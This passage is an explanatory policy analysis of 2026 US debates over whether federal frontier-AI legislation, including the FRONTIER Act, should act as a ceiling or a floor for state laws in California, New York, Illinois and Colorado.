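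Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much broader than the frontier laws, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

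Utah and Colorado were responding to pressure from the federal government, and there is no sign that they were trying to match a laxer state, so neither case is a race to the bottom in the usual sense.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state law.

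### A three-year freeze

Politicians in Washington became more worried about frontier AI in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The administration considered requiring a government review before companies release such models, but chose a voluntary scheme in June.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with over $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

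The draft adopted the structure of the state laws and required more frequent audits than Illinois. But it would have replaced the frontier laws of all three states. According to Trahan's office, it would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

Labour unions and campaign groups opposed the freeze. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, who warned that companies would use it in court against other state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that, as written, its limits on states would make it do more harm than good.

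Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of them had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but that none had reached a vote of the full House.

### The FRONTIER Act as a ceiling

The rules on catastrophic risk went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It was stricter than the state laws in several ways, as Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows:

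- Large developers would need an annual independent audit.
- The very largest would also need continuing assessment by an organisation with a federal licence.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model, or its use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Most fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it lasted. Breaking the rules for 30 days could cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

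The FRONTIER Act would also apply to some companies that the states' revenue test excludes. Its main duties would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $200 million over that period would qualify, although its annual revenue would be far too low for California's main duties.

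But section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the section targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still pass general laws, protect children and regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

As introduced, the bill was a ceiling in those three areas. A ceiling can raise standards when it takes effect, and this one would have required audits that California doesn't. But it would also have prevented California from going further if the federal rules later proved too weak.

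The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have let the federal regulator raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress might have to pass another law to cover them. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

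### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal requirements a minimum rather than a maximum, so that states could keep more protective laws.

If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident and made that rule a ceiling, states couldn't set stricter deadlines, and New York would lose its 72-hour one. If the rule were a floor, New York would keep its deadline, California's 15 days would match the federal minimum, and a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its deadline. Under a floor, Illinois could also start requiring audits twice a year, and other states could copy it. Congress could instead follow the Clean Air Act, which lets other states choose only between California's car standards and the federal ones.

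Technology companies worry that a federal floor would leave them with different rules in every state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the effects of three similar laws that exempt small companies from most requirements.

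For now, a developer that meets the strictest version of each rule in the three frontier laws mostly satisfies the looser versions too. For incident reporting and audits, that means reporting every incident within 72 hours and having an annual audit. The developer still has to file separately with each state, and New York also requires a statement of who owns the company. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the three laws as essentially a national framework already. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a big developer would find it hard to avoid them all. The companies' stronger argument is that a federal floor would let another state later add a requirement that conflicts with the others.

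A federal floor would also require someone to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy to judge for reporting deadlines, but harder if a state law covers more developers while the federal law has bigger fines. Courts might have to compare the laws one provision at a time, and companies wouldn't know which rules applied until the courts ruled.

Some states already limit local AI regulation. California's law overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state, so Chicago can't write stricter rules than Illinois. California and New York can also let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

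Trahan hadn't published the full text of the revised bill by the end of November. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which improves the prospects of a federal floor that states could exceed. But they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state laws.
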